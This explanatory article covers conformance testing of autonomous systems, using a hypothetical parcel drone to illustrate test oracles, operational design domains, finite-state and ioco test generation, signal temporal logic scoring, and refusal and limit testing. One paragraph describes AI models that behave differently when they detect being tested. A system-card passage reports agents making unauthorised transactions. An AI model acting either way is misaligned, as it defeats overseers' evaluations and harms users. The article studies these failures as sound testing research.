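# Pre-deployment conformance testing of autonomous systems: what behavioural screening can and cannot establish

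## What does conformance testing check before release?

Conformance testing means running a system on selected inputs to check whether its behaviour agrees with a specification, which is a written statement of what the system must do, what it must refuse to do and what limits it must not exceed. Engineers have used it for decades on programming languages, document formats and voting machines. They now also use it on autonomous systems, including cars, aircraft, medical devices and software agents that act with little or no human intervention. For some products, a public authority must approve the result before sale. For others, the maker runs the tests and declares that the product complies. Behavioural screening means deciding whether to release a system based only on these results, without examining how it works inside.

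*Conformance Testing 101*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets a modest goal for conformance testing: "a level of assurance" that products meet the requirements they claim to meet. NIST points out that there can be no conformance test for a behaviour that isn't in the specification. For example, a delivery machine that wakes people at six in the morning can still pass if its specification doesn't mention noise.

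### A parcel drone and three checks

Take a hypothetical parcel drone that flies itself between a depot and its customers' gardens. It has an altitude ceiling of 120 metres, a permitted flight area, a rule that it must return home when its battery runs low, and a list of the people who may command it. Before release, testers need to find out whether it performs its task, whether it refuses commands outside its scope, and whether it respects its fixed limits. Here is one requirement of each kind, in the "shall" form that engineers use:

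- Task: on an order from a person on the command list, the drone shall carry the parcel to the ordered address inside the permitted area, set it down there and fly home.
- Refusal: the drone shall not carry out a command from anyone who is not on the command list.
- Limit: the drone shall not fly higher than 120 metres above the ground directly beneath it, whatever command it receives.

An out-of-scope command is an instruction that the system can receive but is not authorised or not designed to carry out. Examples are the stranger's order in the refusal requirement and an order from a listed person to tow a boat. A fixed limit is a bound that must hold whatever anyone tells the system. A tester can check a refusal by sending an instruction and watching the response, but checking the ceiling requires monitoring the height throughout every flight, because a gust or a faulty altimeter can lift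 the drone past 120 metres without any instruction.

The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, divides an agent's goals in nearly the same way. Transient goals are targets that the agent reaches and then drops, such as completing a delivery. Invariant goals are constraints that it must always maintain, such as avoiding collisions. He treats authority, meaning what the agent may do and what it may require of others, as a separate attribute. He also explains that an agent must pursue both kinds of goal together, because only transient goals produce progress and only invariant goals prevent bad outcomes. For example, a drone that never leaves its pad passes two of the three checks, since it stays under the ceiling and obeys no strangers, but it does no useful work.

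Requirements can also conflict. If the battery runs low one street short of the customer, the system can't both complete its task and follow the rule to return home. The specification has to state which requirement takes priority, and a tester who checks each one separately will never create the conflict needed to test that priority.

At least for software agents built on large language models, testers mostly check whether the agent does its task. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites evidence from open-source agent projects that only about 7 to 8 per cent of tests address security, performance, resilience, privacy or compliance with policy. These categories don't match refusals and limits exactly, but they would cover most refusals and many limits.

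### Who decides what counts as a pass

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the system under test, the output, and the test oracle, which is the rule, program or person that decides whether the output is correct. The review's example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A tester enters 1900 and gets the answer "no". That answer is correct, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, but the test has no result without an oracle that can determine this.

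The oracle for the drone's ceiling is easy to build. An independent altimeter logs the height, and a program compares the log with 120. The delivery task is harder to check because whether the drone set the parcel down "there" might depend on a hedge or a locked gate. For a while, the oracle for this will probably be a person. It also has to check the whole flight, since a drone can deliver on time after cutting a corner outside its permitted area. Huo and colleagues make the same point about software agents, many of whose failures are visible only in the trajectory, the step-by-step record of what the agent did.

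Oracles can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) points out that test runs use the oracle without checking it, so its errors go unnoticed. If the reference altimeter reads five metres low, a flight at 124 metres is logged as 119 and passes, and repeating the test gives the same result.

### Where the system is meant to work

Makers can't promise that a delivery drone will work in all weather, so engineers write down the conditions they designed it to operate in, such as place, weather, speed and traffic. These conditions are called the operational design domain, or ODD, a term from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving. The British Standards Institution glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats the definition and lists the usual kinds of restriction: environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain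 traffic or road features. The drone's domain might be daylight, no ice, and wind below ten metres a second, within the permitted flight area.

Some operating conditions can change after a system has set off. The drone can always turn round before the edge of its map, but the wind can rise while it is in the air. *Defining the operating environment*, Richard Hawkins's guidance for road vehicles from the University of York, therefore asks the maker to show that the vehicle behaves safely inside its domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. For the drone, this means a test in which the wind passes ten metres a second halfway to the customer. To pass, the drone must notice the change and then land or turn back.

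Where a maker can't demonstrate enough safety, Hawkins recommends restricting the operational design domain (ODD) further. This is honest, but it makes a pass easier to get and less informative, so readers need to know the ODD to interpret any test result. Omissions from the ODD are a bigger problem. Hawkins gives the example of cameras that work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles. If the ODD doesn't mention lighting, testers may never consider low sun, which could surface later as an unanticipated hazard. Published checklists of conditions help, though Hawkins says none is claimed to be complete, and a very detailed description can become too large to handle. An international standard, ISO 34503:2023, now covers how to write an ODD, and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is a guide to applying it.

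### Built to the specification, or right for the use

The requirement above measures the drone's 120-metre ceiling from the ground directly beneath it. If the specification measured it from the take-off point instead, testers could launch from the depot, log hundreds of flights, find none above 120 metres and record a pass. The drone could then cross a valley whose floor is 100 metres below the depot and still meet the specification while flying up to 220 metres above the people there, perhaps among other aircraft.

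Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that they built the system to the specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is right for the use. NASA's systems engineering handbook frames these as the questions "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" According to the handbook, engineers and technicians run verification tests in a controlled environment, with instruments, against the approved requirements. Validation tests put the product in realistic or simulated conditions to find out whether typical users could do their work with it.

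Conformance testing belongs to verification, and it is only one way of doing it. NASA also accepts analysis, inspection or demonstration as proof that a product meets a "shall" statement. It does sometimes turn up faults in the specification as a by-product. According to NIST's *What is this thing called Conformance?*, people who examine a specification closely enough to test against it often discover errors or ambiguities, which they can send back to its authors. The valley would probably escape them, since "above the take-off point" is neither ambiguous nor inconsistent. It is just the wrong rule for hilly country. (The same NIST bulletin uses "validation" for something else, the running of an official test suite in a prescribed manner. The word needs watching.)

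### Dijkstra's multiplier

Mark Skall (2001), also of NIST, describes conformance testing as black-box testing, in which the tester can see a system's inputs and outputs but not its internal structure. White-box testing also uses the system's code, parameters or internal states. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra addressed how much a tester loses without that internal access.

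Dijkstra's university had installed a computer that was documented as having a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing the circuit exhaustively would have meant trying 2^54 multiplications, about 18 quadrillion. Each took only some tens of microseconds, but the full set would have taken more than 10,000 years. *On the reliability of programs*, one of his lecture texts, puts the time for the same machine at 2^40 seconds, or roughly 30,000 years, at 2^14 multiplications a second. A tester can therefore try only a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss entire classes of critical ones. The circuit itself would perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right. Dijkstra drew his best-known remark from this example, that program testing "can be used to show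 the presence of bugs ...".

The drone is harder to test exhaustively than the multiplier. If its flight area is divided into a grid of 100 by 100 squares, then 120 heights, 100 levels of battery charge, ten wind speeds and eight wind directions give 9.6 billion situations. Testing each for one minute would take about 18,000 years. This count leaves out rain, birds, other aircraft, everything in the camera's view and anything people might say to the drone.

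A computer can run a leap-year function on every year from 1 to 9999 in a moment, and if all the answers are right, the function has no fault on that range. Dijkstra's claim that testing can never show the absence of bugs is therefore a little too strong as a general law. But his argument concerns mechanisms with too many inputs to try, which include any autonomous system worth building.

NIST calls its method falsification testing. Testers try various combinations of legal and illegal inputs and compare the outputs with the expected results. Passing every test does not rule out a violation in some untested area, though a larger and more varied set of inputs justifies more confidence. NIST says that a failure proves non-conformance "with certainty", but this is true only if the expected results are correct and the test equipment works. NASA's handbook says that when a result differs from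 what engineers expected, they should stop and find out whether the fault lies in the product or in the test.

Dijkstra's own answer was to look inside the mechanism. If an engineer can see how it works, a few cases and some reasoning may show that all the others must work too. For example, if the drone's software has one line that compares every requested height with 120 and passes on the smaller number, an engineer who reads that line knows that the motors will never receive a target above 120, whatever height is requested. There is then no need to test the billions of possible requests, though the altimeter and the effect of gusts still need testing.

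### What training changes

This option is more limited when the component is learned. Engineers do not write its rules, but run a training process that adjusts its parameters until its outputs fit many examples or earn a high enough score. According to Sifakis, the behaviour of these systems emerges from the interaction of millions of parameters and not from explicit rules. A tester with complete white-box access to a learned pilot can read every parameter without finding a line that corresponds to the 120-metre requirement, and so must again rely mostly on sampling flights.

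Makers also tend to use machine learning for tasks whose rules nobody can write down. "Do not set the parcel down near a child" is easy to say but very hard to define in terms of camera pixels, which makes it hard to build an oracle too. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton of the car-parts maker Bosch writes that engineers testing automated driving struggle to define what counts as a pass without a detailed specification of the right behaviour under all conditions. He adds that when a system fails on the road, its opacity may prevent them from establishing what state it was in at the time. Engineers then learn less even from a failure, the one informative result in Dijkstra's scheme.

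Huo and colleagues observe that an agent built on a large language model may respond differently to the same input on different runs, so a test can pass once and fail the next time with no change to the system. Several responses may also be equally acceptable. Dijkstra's multiplier needed only one trial per pair of numbers, but if the parcel drone used a language model to interpret its commands, a single refusal of a stranger's order would be weak evidence that it would refuse the same order again. Huo and colleagues also find no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs, so testers decide project by project.

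The maker doesn't have to leave the ceiling to a learned pilot. The line that picks the smaller number can sit between the pilot and the motors, in ordinary code that an engineer can read. The same kind of code can enforce the edge of the flight area and the command list. It is poorly suited to the rule about the child in the garden, because it would first have to recognise a child, and in practice that means another learned component.

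The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US research organisation that works for the Department of Defense, holds that the usual sequence of diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests cannot cover every decision context an autonomous system could face. It also notes that some systems may keep modifying their own logic after release. If a drone keeps learning in use, its test record describes only the version first released.

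## How does a requirement become a test with a clear pass or fail?

To test a drone against a "shall" requirement, somebody has to choose the inputs, decide what to record and write a rule that turns the record into a pass or fail. Engineers can do nearly all of this mechanically for a component that takes a few commands and gives a few responses. For requirements on height and speed, they can also compute the verdict from a flight log. Judgements about what a camera sees are much harder to reduce to a rule.

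### Three tests for a launch lock

Suppose the parcel drone has a launch lock. When an operator sends a code, the drone gives no response, but it takes off at the next launch command. It refuses a launch command sent without a fresh code. Engineers can describe this as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and specifies the output and next state for each input in each state. The lock has two states, locked and unlocked. A code always leaves it unlocked, and a launch command always leaves it locked.

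The classical way to derive tests from such a machine is the W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii published in 1973 and T. S. Chow, independently, in 1978. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe how to build each test by joining three pieces:

- an input sequence that brings the machine to a known state (for the lock, either nothing at all or "code");
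- any sequence of up to k + 1 further inputs, where k is the number of extra states that the tester thinks the real system might have;
- a sequence whose outputs reveal which state the machine is now in (for the lock, "launch" is enough).

The suite is C · I^(≤k+1) · W, where C is the set of opening sequences, I is the set of inputs, W is the set of closing sequences, and the dots mean "followed by". With k = 0, three tests remain for the lock after the tester drops those that are just the beginning of longer ones. The tester restarts the lock before each test.

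- Launch, launch: the drone must refuse twice.
- Code, code, launch: the drone must take off.
- Code, launch, launch: the drone must take off, then refuse.

If the real lock has no more than two states and passes all three tests, it will respond correctly to every sequence of codes and launches, however long. The tests show that the lock responds differently to "launch" before and after a code, so it must have two distinct states. They then check which state each input leads to from each state. Because the number of states is limited, three short tests can show the absence of bugs for infinitely many sequences, which Dijkstra held that testing could never do.

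Suppose a programming error lets the third launch command in a row through without a code. This lock has a third state, which it enters after one refusal, and it passes all three tests. Setting k = 1 gives six tests. One of them sends "launch" three times, which exposes the fault.

### The price of an extra state

For this lock, the suite has 3 × 2^k tests, where k is the number of extra states allowed. Ten extra states take 3,072 tests, and twenty take more than three million. Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, give a general bound on the number of tests, proportional to n² × p^(k+1) for a specification with n states and p inputs. Each extra state multiplies this bound by p. Later methods choose the closing sequences more cleverly and often produce smaller suites, but none improves on the W-method in the worst case, because a tester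 must still try all the sequences in the middle.

Testers also have to assume a limit. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test in a suite has N inputs, a system can behave perfectly for N inputs, differently after that, and still pass. They use the term "fault domain" for the set of systems that a tester is prepared to consider, and a suite is complete only relative to a fault domain.

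They also doubt that the usual domain, all machines with up to a few more states than the specification, is realistic. Each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. If the specification has 20 states and ten commands, and the controller contains one such variable that the specification omits, the controller may have 20 extra states, which raises the bound on the number of tests by a factor of 10^20. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs has no sensible way to rule out such a variable.

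They instead limit how far away the extra states can be, by assuming that every state of the real system lies within k inputs of a situation the tester knows how to reach. They prove that the W-method and several of its relatives, though not all, are complete for this larger domain too. One model of the network software in the FreeBSD operating system has 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2, the domain for that model includes systems with up to 9,309 states. The same tests therefore cover more systems, but a suite built for k = 2 could still miss a distant fault, such as the drone's lock giving way only after twenty refusals in a row.

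Vaandrager and Melse acknowledge that no one knows how often real faults fall inside the new domain. But they cite encouraging experiments in which Hübner and colleagues planted faults in the software of a speed monitor and an airbag controller. Test suites from the W-method and a closely related method were significantly better than random tests at finding these faults, even when the faults lay outside the domain for which the suites were complete.

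### Gaps in the specification

The W-method compares machines that have exactly one correct response to each input. Requirements are often looser. If a listed person gives an order in doubtful weather, the drone's specification might permit it either to take off or to send a message declining the order, and the specification might not cover some commands at all.

Tretmans, in *Test Generation with Inputs, Outputs, and Quiescence*, sets out a theory for such cases. He assumes that the real system accepts every input at every moment, since nobody can stop people from sending it commands, while the specification may leave some inputs undefined. He also assumes that some formal model of the real system exists, even though nobody knows it. His relation, called ioco for input-output conformance, has a compact definition, which *Logical characterisations, rule formats and compositionality for input-output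 conformance simulation* (2024) gives in this form:

i ioco s if and only if out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ), for every sequence σ in s.

Here i is the implementation, s is the specification and σ is a sequence of inputs and outputs. After any sequence that the specification contains, the implementation may produce only outputs that the specification permits at that point.

The full version of ioco also treats silence as an output. *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing* (2016) explains that otherwise a system that never did anything would conform. A tester can't wait forever to confirm that a drone is silent, so in practice the tester records silence when a time limit passes without an output. *Time for Quiescence* (2025) builds these time limits into the model.

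At each step of a test, the tester sends an input that the specification covers, waits for an output, or stops and records a pass. The test ends with a fail if the system produces an output, or stays silent, when the specification doesn't permit it. Tretmans proves that tests of this kind never fail a correct system and that the full set of them detects every incorrect one. That set is usually infinite, so any real test campaign is a sample from it. *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco* (2014) shows that a finite suite can be complete, but only within a fault domain chosen in advance and under further assumptions about the specification and the system.

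Ioco doesn't require a system to produce every output its specification permits. Suppose a drone that receives a valid order in doubtful weather may either take off or send a message declining the order. A drone that always takes off conforms, and so does one that always declines. A drone that sounds a siren or does nothing fails, because the specification permits neither response. *Talking quiescence* (2012) has an abstract example with the same pattern of verdicts. To catch the drone that always declines, engineers would have to tighten the specification, for example by permitting the message only when the wind is above its limit.

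The tolerance has a more serious consequence for commands that the specification leaves out. If the specification describes only orders from people on the command list, then no specified sequence contains a stranger's order, and ioco places no condition on what happens after one. The drone could carry off a parcel for the stranger and still conform. Tretmans discusses conf, an older relation that is also restricted to specified sequences, and says the restriction is practical because testers can ignore the "huge complement" of those sequences. He adds that conf therefore checks that a system does what it should, but not that it avoids what it shouldn't. The remedy is to add the stranger's order to the specification in every state where it could arrive, with refusal as the only permitted response.

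A command can also be defined in one situation and not in another. Suppose that after an order the drone may be in flight or still waiting for its parcel, and that the specification defines "cancel" only for flight. Under ioco, testers still try "order, cancel" and hold the drone to the responses listed for flight, even if it is waiting. *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* (2019) describes a variant, uioco, which leaves such sequences out. Testers using uioco check less behaviour, but they won't fail a waiting drone for how it responds to an undefined command.

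### Scoring a flight log

The drone's ceiling is hard to express as a list of inputs and outputs, because height changes continuously and the limit applies at every instant. Engineers can write such requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions on measured quantities over time. Its formulas combine comparisons, such as "height is at most 120", using words like "and", "or" and "not", and three time operators: always (G), eventually (F) and until (U). If h(t) is the drone's height above the ground directly beneath it, the ceiling becomes G(h(t) ≤ 120).

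A formula of this kind gives a number as well as a verdict. The number, called the robustness value, is positive if the flight satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it, and its size is the margin. For the ceiling, the value is the smallest gap between the limit and the height at any moment of the flight:

ρ = min over t of (120 − h(t))

If the height limit is 120 metres, a flight that peaks at 112 metres passes with a margin of 8 metres, while one that peaks at 124 metres fails by 4, even if it is above the limit for only a second.

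The margin shows how much measurement error there can be before the verdict is wrong. If the altimeter reads 5 metres low, the flight logged at 112 metres really reached 117. If the log also has only one reading per second and the drone can climb or sink at 5 metres a second, it could have risen another 2.5 metres and come back down between readings. That makes 119.5 metres, which is still under the 120-metre limit. A flight logged at 118 metres would also pass, but with the same two errors it could have reached 125.5 metres.

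Time limits work in a similar way. The rule about low batteries might become

G(battery < 20% → F[0, 300](distance to depot < 5 m)),

which means that whenever the charge is below 20 per cent, the drone must come within 5 metres of the depot in the next 300 seconds. "Always" takes the smallest value over time and "eventually" takes the largest, since one success is enough. The score for "if A then B" is the larger of the scores for "not A" and for B.

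This last rule can produce odd scores. Suppose the drone lands 12 metres from the depot with 19 per cent of its charge left and stays there. It is 7 metres too far away, but its charge is only 1 percentage point under the threshold, so the formula's score is −1. The negative sign correctly indicates that the flight fails, but the size of the score means little because the formula has compared metres with percentage points. Engineers have to rescale the quantities before they can read such a score as a margin.

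### Scoring learned robots

The scoring uses only a log of each run, so it works even on a controller whose internal workings nobody can interpret. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) uses it to simulate a regulator who must judge a robot with a learned controller from its behaviour alone. The regulator writes rules in STL, collects a set of runs and scores every run against every rule. For each rule, the regulator reports the share of runs that pass, the average score, the worst score and the average score among failed runs. The designers then change the rewards used in training, retrain the controller and submit it again.

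The team at the University of Maryland tried this on a driver for the video game Mario Kart and on the navigation of a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Each had three rules. The kart had to stay below 90 kilometres an hour, return to the track within 60 time steps of leaving it, and not accelerate during a sharp turn until the turn had levelled out. The robot had to end any sharp turn within 50 steps, reach its goal within 800 steps, and move away within 50 steps if it came closer than half a metre to an obstacle. The kart's figures come from 100 runs of each version of the controller.

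| Rule | Runs passing before retraining | Runs passing after | Worst score before | Worst score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kart: speed limit | 30% | 83% | −12 | −10 |
| Kart: return to track | 8% | 99% | −19 | −19 |
| Kart: wait to accelerate | 87% | 95% | −2.14 | −2.14 |
| Robot: no long sharp turns | 9% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Robot: reach goal in time | 18% | 54% | −1.66 | −0.88 |
| Robot: leave obstacles | 45% | 67% | −0.23 | −0.22 |

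Every pass rate rose. The paper reports an average gain of 43.8 percentage points, but that figure includes a gain of 53 points for the robot's sharp turns, where the reported rate rose from 9 to 36 per cent, a gain of only 27. Using 27 instead gives an average of 39.5. The abstract also reports a 27 per cent improvement in smooth navigation for the physical robot, but the account of the physical trials reports only that its path looked smoother.

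It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the regulator's feedback. The designers rewarded the controllers more directly for obeying some of the rules that the regulator then retested, so better scores were to be expected. The team described the robot's first controller as under-trained, and the second had a few hundred more training episodes. No comparison controller received the extra training without the feedback.

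The worst scores show how severe the failures were, which the pass rates don't measure. After retraining, the kart returned to the track in time in 99 per cent of its runs, but the remaining failure was as bad as any before. It broke the speed limit in 17 per cent of runs, usually by less than before, but its worst excess hardly changed. If a requirement must hold on every flight, any one of those runs is enough for a fail. Sakano and colleagues also warn that scores from different rules have no common scale, so a −10 for speed can't be compared with a −0.03 for turning.

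Translating the rule into a formula can introduce errors, and Sakano and colleagues list ambiguous translation among the method's limitations. Their kart rule may be an example. As printed, its formula applies only when the turning rate is above 1, so if left and right turns have opposite signs, it covers turns in only one direction. The corresponding formula for the robot uses the absolute value of the turning rate and covers both directions.

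### Choosing which flights to make

A score gives the result of one flight, but testers still need to decide which flights to make. Sakano and colleagues do not address this problem. All 100 runs of the kart, for example, used the same track and conditions, and differed only because the controller chose its actions partly at random.

The oldest approach is to divide the possible inputs into classes whose members the system should treat alike, and to test a few members of each. The drone should fly to requested heights up to 120 metres and refuse or reduce any above that, so requested heights fall into at least two classes. Negative heights and requests in feet probably need their own classes. If the system does treat all members of a class alike, one test per class is enough.

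Testers then add values at the edges, because programmers often make mistakes there. Writing "less than" where the requirement needs "at most" affects a request for exactly 120 metres and no other. So the tester tries 119, 120 and 121. A request for 400 feet is another good candidate, since it looks like a round number below the ceiling and is in fact 121.9 metres. (Where the code is available, testers can also measure how much of it their tests have run.)

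Some faults appear only when several conditions coincide. Suppose that the parcel is light or heavy, the wind is calm or strong, and the battery is full or half charged. There are eight combinations, but four flights are enough to include every pair of values:

- light parcel, calm wind, full battery;
- light parcel, strong wind, half-charged battery;
- heavy parcel, calm wind, half-charged battery;
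- heavy parcel, strong wind, full battery.

If a test suite covers every pair of parameter values, any fault that needs only two of those values has a chance to appear. Covering pairs takes fewer tests than covering every combination, and the difference grows quickly with the number of parameters and values. Five parameters with four values each have 4^5 = 1,024 combinations, but 16 tests can cover every pair. There are ten ways to choose two of the five parameters and 16 pairs of values for each choice, which makes 160 pairs. Each test covers ten pairs, so at least 16 tests are needed, and a suite of 16 must include every pair exactly once.

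The four drone flights also show the limit of the method. None of them combines a heavy parcel, a strong wind and a half-charged battery, which is probably the flight an experienced pilot would worry about most. In the larger example, the 16 tests include only a quarter of the 640 possible triples. Covering every triple takes at least 64 tests, still far fewer than 1,024. Whether covering triples is enough depends on how many conditions must combine to trigger the worst fault, which the tester has to guess. Testers can also choose tests by searching a simulator for failures, which doesn't require a fixed list of values.

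### When nobody can state the right answer

All these methods need a test oracle, but for many tasks nobody can supply the right answer with reasonable effort, which testers call the oracle problem. A planner may find a route across town that avoids schools, other aircraft and strong gusts, but an engineer may be able to confirm that it is the shortest safe route only by writing a second planner. The rule about a child in the garden has the same problem.

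Metamorphic testing avoids part of the problem by comparing several outputs. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer for any single run, only how the answers to related inputs should compare. For example, if the tester closes another street to the drone, the shortest permitted route can't become shorter. If the planner returns a shorter route after the closure, at least one of its two answers is wrong. A tester can also mirror a picture of a garden or darken it slightly, and require the same decision about whether to set the parcel down. One collection of pictures can yield thousands of tests this way without anyone labelling them.

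The relation has to be chosen carefully so that it is true. A flight should take equally long in both directions on a calm day, but not in a wind. A more basic weakness is that the test misses consistent errors. If the drone's software overlooks the child in both the original picture and the mirrored one, the two decisions agree and the test passes. Metamorphic tests can reveal faults where there is no other oracle, but a pass doesn't show that either answer was right, so a person still needs to judge some pictures.

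### Completeness and neural networks

Each method that reaches a firm conclusion from a limited number of tests assumes something about the faults that could exist. The W-method assumes a limit on the number of states or on their distance. One test per class is enough if the system treats the class uniformly, and testing every pair of conditions is enough if no fault needs more than two. These assumptions can be reasonable for the launch lock, where an engineer can read the code and count the variables, but most of them fail for a neural network.

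The W-method can be impractical even for a system with only one state. A network whose output depends only on the current picture is such a system, and the W-method's suite for it consists of every possible input, tried once. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has more than 10^24,000 possible versions, so this is the exhaustive testing that Dijkstra ruled out for his multiplier. If the output also depends on earlier inputs, as a language model's does within a conversation, the number of states is enormous too. With or without memory, there is usually no specification machine to compare the network with.

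The assumption that classes are uniform fails because engineers define them in their own terms, such as "a lawn with a child on it", and a trained network need not divide pictures in the same way. The network may handle one such lawn correctly and another wrongly because of a shadow. The assumption about pairs also fails, since a decision may depend on thousands of pixels together.

In theory, randomness is less of an obstacle to testing. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to machines in which the same input can lead to several different states, though their method still needs a known set of inputs and a limit on the faults. Such extensions need care. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that for some classes of system the standard W-method misses faults unless testers use a stricter criterion to choose the sequences that tell states apart.

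Testers also assume, though they rarely say so, that the system behaves under test as it would in use. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) drops this assumption and considers AI models whose behaviour can depend on any signal correlated with being tested. It concludes that passing a finite set of tests then shows only that a model belongs to a group whose members behave alike under test but may behave differently elsewhere. The signal could be as simple as the style of the test questions, and the model need not intend to deceive. In the launch lock example, the signal would be an extra input that stays at the same setting throughout the tests, and the tester may not know it exists.

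## How do testers check refusals and fixed limits?

Before testers can check whether the parcel drone refuses the commands it should, someone has to list those commands. The list can never be complete, because people can send the drone anything. Testers therefore group bad commands by what is wrong with them, since a drone may handle one kind well and another badly.

### Five kinds of bad command

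| Class | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | A requested height of −40 metres | Reject it and report the error |
| Unauthorised | A delivery order from someone who is not on the command list | Reject it |
| Outside the operational design domain | A listed customer's order when the wind is 14 metres a second | Decline it |
| In conflict with another command | Two listed people send the same parcel to different addresses | Ask, and wait for an answer |
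| Harmless singly, but breaching a limit in sequence | "Climb 50 metres", sent three times from the ground | Obey twice, then refuse |

Whether a command is authorised depends on both the command and its sender. A customer may order a delivery but presumably may not add a neighbour to the command list. With five kinds of sender, ten commands and six situations, such as waiting on the pad or climbing, there are 300 combinations, so testers can try them all.

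Sequences of commands are much harder to test. Every message in the climbing example is valid and comes from the right person, so software that checks each message separately will accept them all. Ten commands make 100,000 sequences of five, and a tester who restarts the drone before each command will never try any of them. Checking the result of a command usually works better than checking its wording. If the software adds the requested climb to the current height and compares the total with 120, it will stop the drone at the ceiling however the sender splits up the climb.

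The right response also depends on where the drone is. A drone that refuses a command on the pad stays safe, but one that refuses in the air must keep flying, so the specification must also include a safe state, such as hovering, landing or returning home. None of these is always safe, because hovering drains the battery and the nearest landing place may be a road.

The drone could instead hand over control to a remote pilot, if the pilot has time to understand the situation. Suppose rising wind leaves ten seconds to turn back, and the pilot, who is watching several drones, needs twenty to take over. The drone needs a default action for the time before the pilot responds. The test should include a case where the pilot never responds.

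Asking for clarification raises a similar problem. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that describes how its AI models should behave. As the blogger thezvi summarises it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model should seek clarification where needed or offer a safer alternative, and should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. Testers need to check what the system does after it asks, as well as whether it asks. This takes four runs, in which the person says yes, says no, doesn't reply, or gives a vague reply such as "do what you think best". The system should act only in the first.

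### Two ways to be wrong

The drone can accept a command it should refuse (a false acceptance) or refuse one it should carry out (a false refusal). Designers can often reduce one error by allowing more of the other, so neither error rate means much without the other.

Suppose a test campaign on the drone gives these results:

| Commands | Right response | Tried | Wrong responses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
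| Valid orders in light wind | Carry out | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Valid orders in wind of 8 to 10 metres a second | Carry out | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Malformed | Reject | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Unauthorised | Reject | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Outside the design domain | Decline | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| In conflict | Ask | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Breaching a limit in sequence | Refuse the last command | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Overall, the drone wrongly accepted 18 of 500 bad commands (3.6 per cent) and wrongly refused 25 of 550 valid ones (4.5 per cent). Each overall rate hides a serious fault. The drone accepted most of the command sequences that took it past a limit, and it refused two in five valid commands in wind that its specification permits.

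The totals also depend on what the testers chose to send. A program can generate thousands of malformed messages, but someone has to devise each dangerous sequence. If the testers had sent 3,000 malformed messages instead of 300, and the drone had rejected them all, the rate of false acceptance would have fallen from 3.6 to 0.6 per cent with no change to the drone. Reporting each class separately prevents this distortion. It also shows how little evidence some rows contain, since 20 sequences are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and even 300 messages with no false acceptances are compatible with a true rate of nearly 1 per cent.

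False refusals can be dangerous too. A drone makes this error when it declines a delivery on a breezy day, but also when it ignores a remote pilot's order to land because the radio garbled the pilot's identity code.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released in September with the company's most capable model, breaks some results down by class. OpenAI gave its models tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions in simulated workplace software, such as email and sales applications. Astra caused a harmful outcome in 3.4 per cent of cases overall, but the rate was 6.8 per cent for unauthorised transactions and zero for destructive actions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an overall rate of 18.8 per cent and a rate of 38 per cent for unauthorised transactions.

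OpenAI then gave the models a written policy on when they must stop and get the user's approval. Sol's overall rate fell to 8 per cent and its rate for transactions fell to 7.4 per cent, so many of its earlier failures came from lacking instructions on when to ask. Astra's overall rate fell only slightly, to 3 per cent.

Each of these tasks could be completed safely, so a tester could also have counted false refusals. The published table covers only harmful outcomes, so a model that abandoned every task would get the best possible score, zero. For requests for harmful content, OpenAI does plot harmful responses against false refusals. It reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones.

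### Pushing against the ceiling

A fixed limit must hold on every flight, so testers try to make the drone break it. Requests for 119, 120 and 121 metres show whether the software compares numbers correctly, but they don't show whether the drone can stop in time. If it climbs at v = 5 metres a second and can slow down by a = 2 metres a second every second, it needs

v² / (2a) = 25 / 4 = 6.25 metres

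to stop. A drone that starts to brake at 118 metres may reject the request for 121 and still peak at 124.25 on its way to 120. Boundary tests in the air therefore approach the limit at full speed, and in rising air if the testers can find some.

Much of the code that protects a limit runs only when something else has failed, so ordinary flights never test it. Testers therefore cause failures on purpose, a method called fault injection. They might unplug the satellite receiver, stop a motor, delay messages, or replace the altimeter's readings with false ones. They fly the same mission with and without the fault and check whether the drone stayed within its limits and reached a safe state.

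How a sensor fails affects how easily software can detect the fault. Software can easily notice an altimeter that sends nothing. If the altimeter is stuck at 80 metres, its readings seem normal while the drone flies level, but the software won't stop the drone from climbing indefinitely. An altimeter that drifts by a centimetre a second is 12 metres out after 20 minutes, without a sudden jump that software could detect. The drone could detect either fault by comparing the altimeter with satellite navigation, and testers check whether it does so soon enough.

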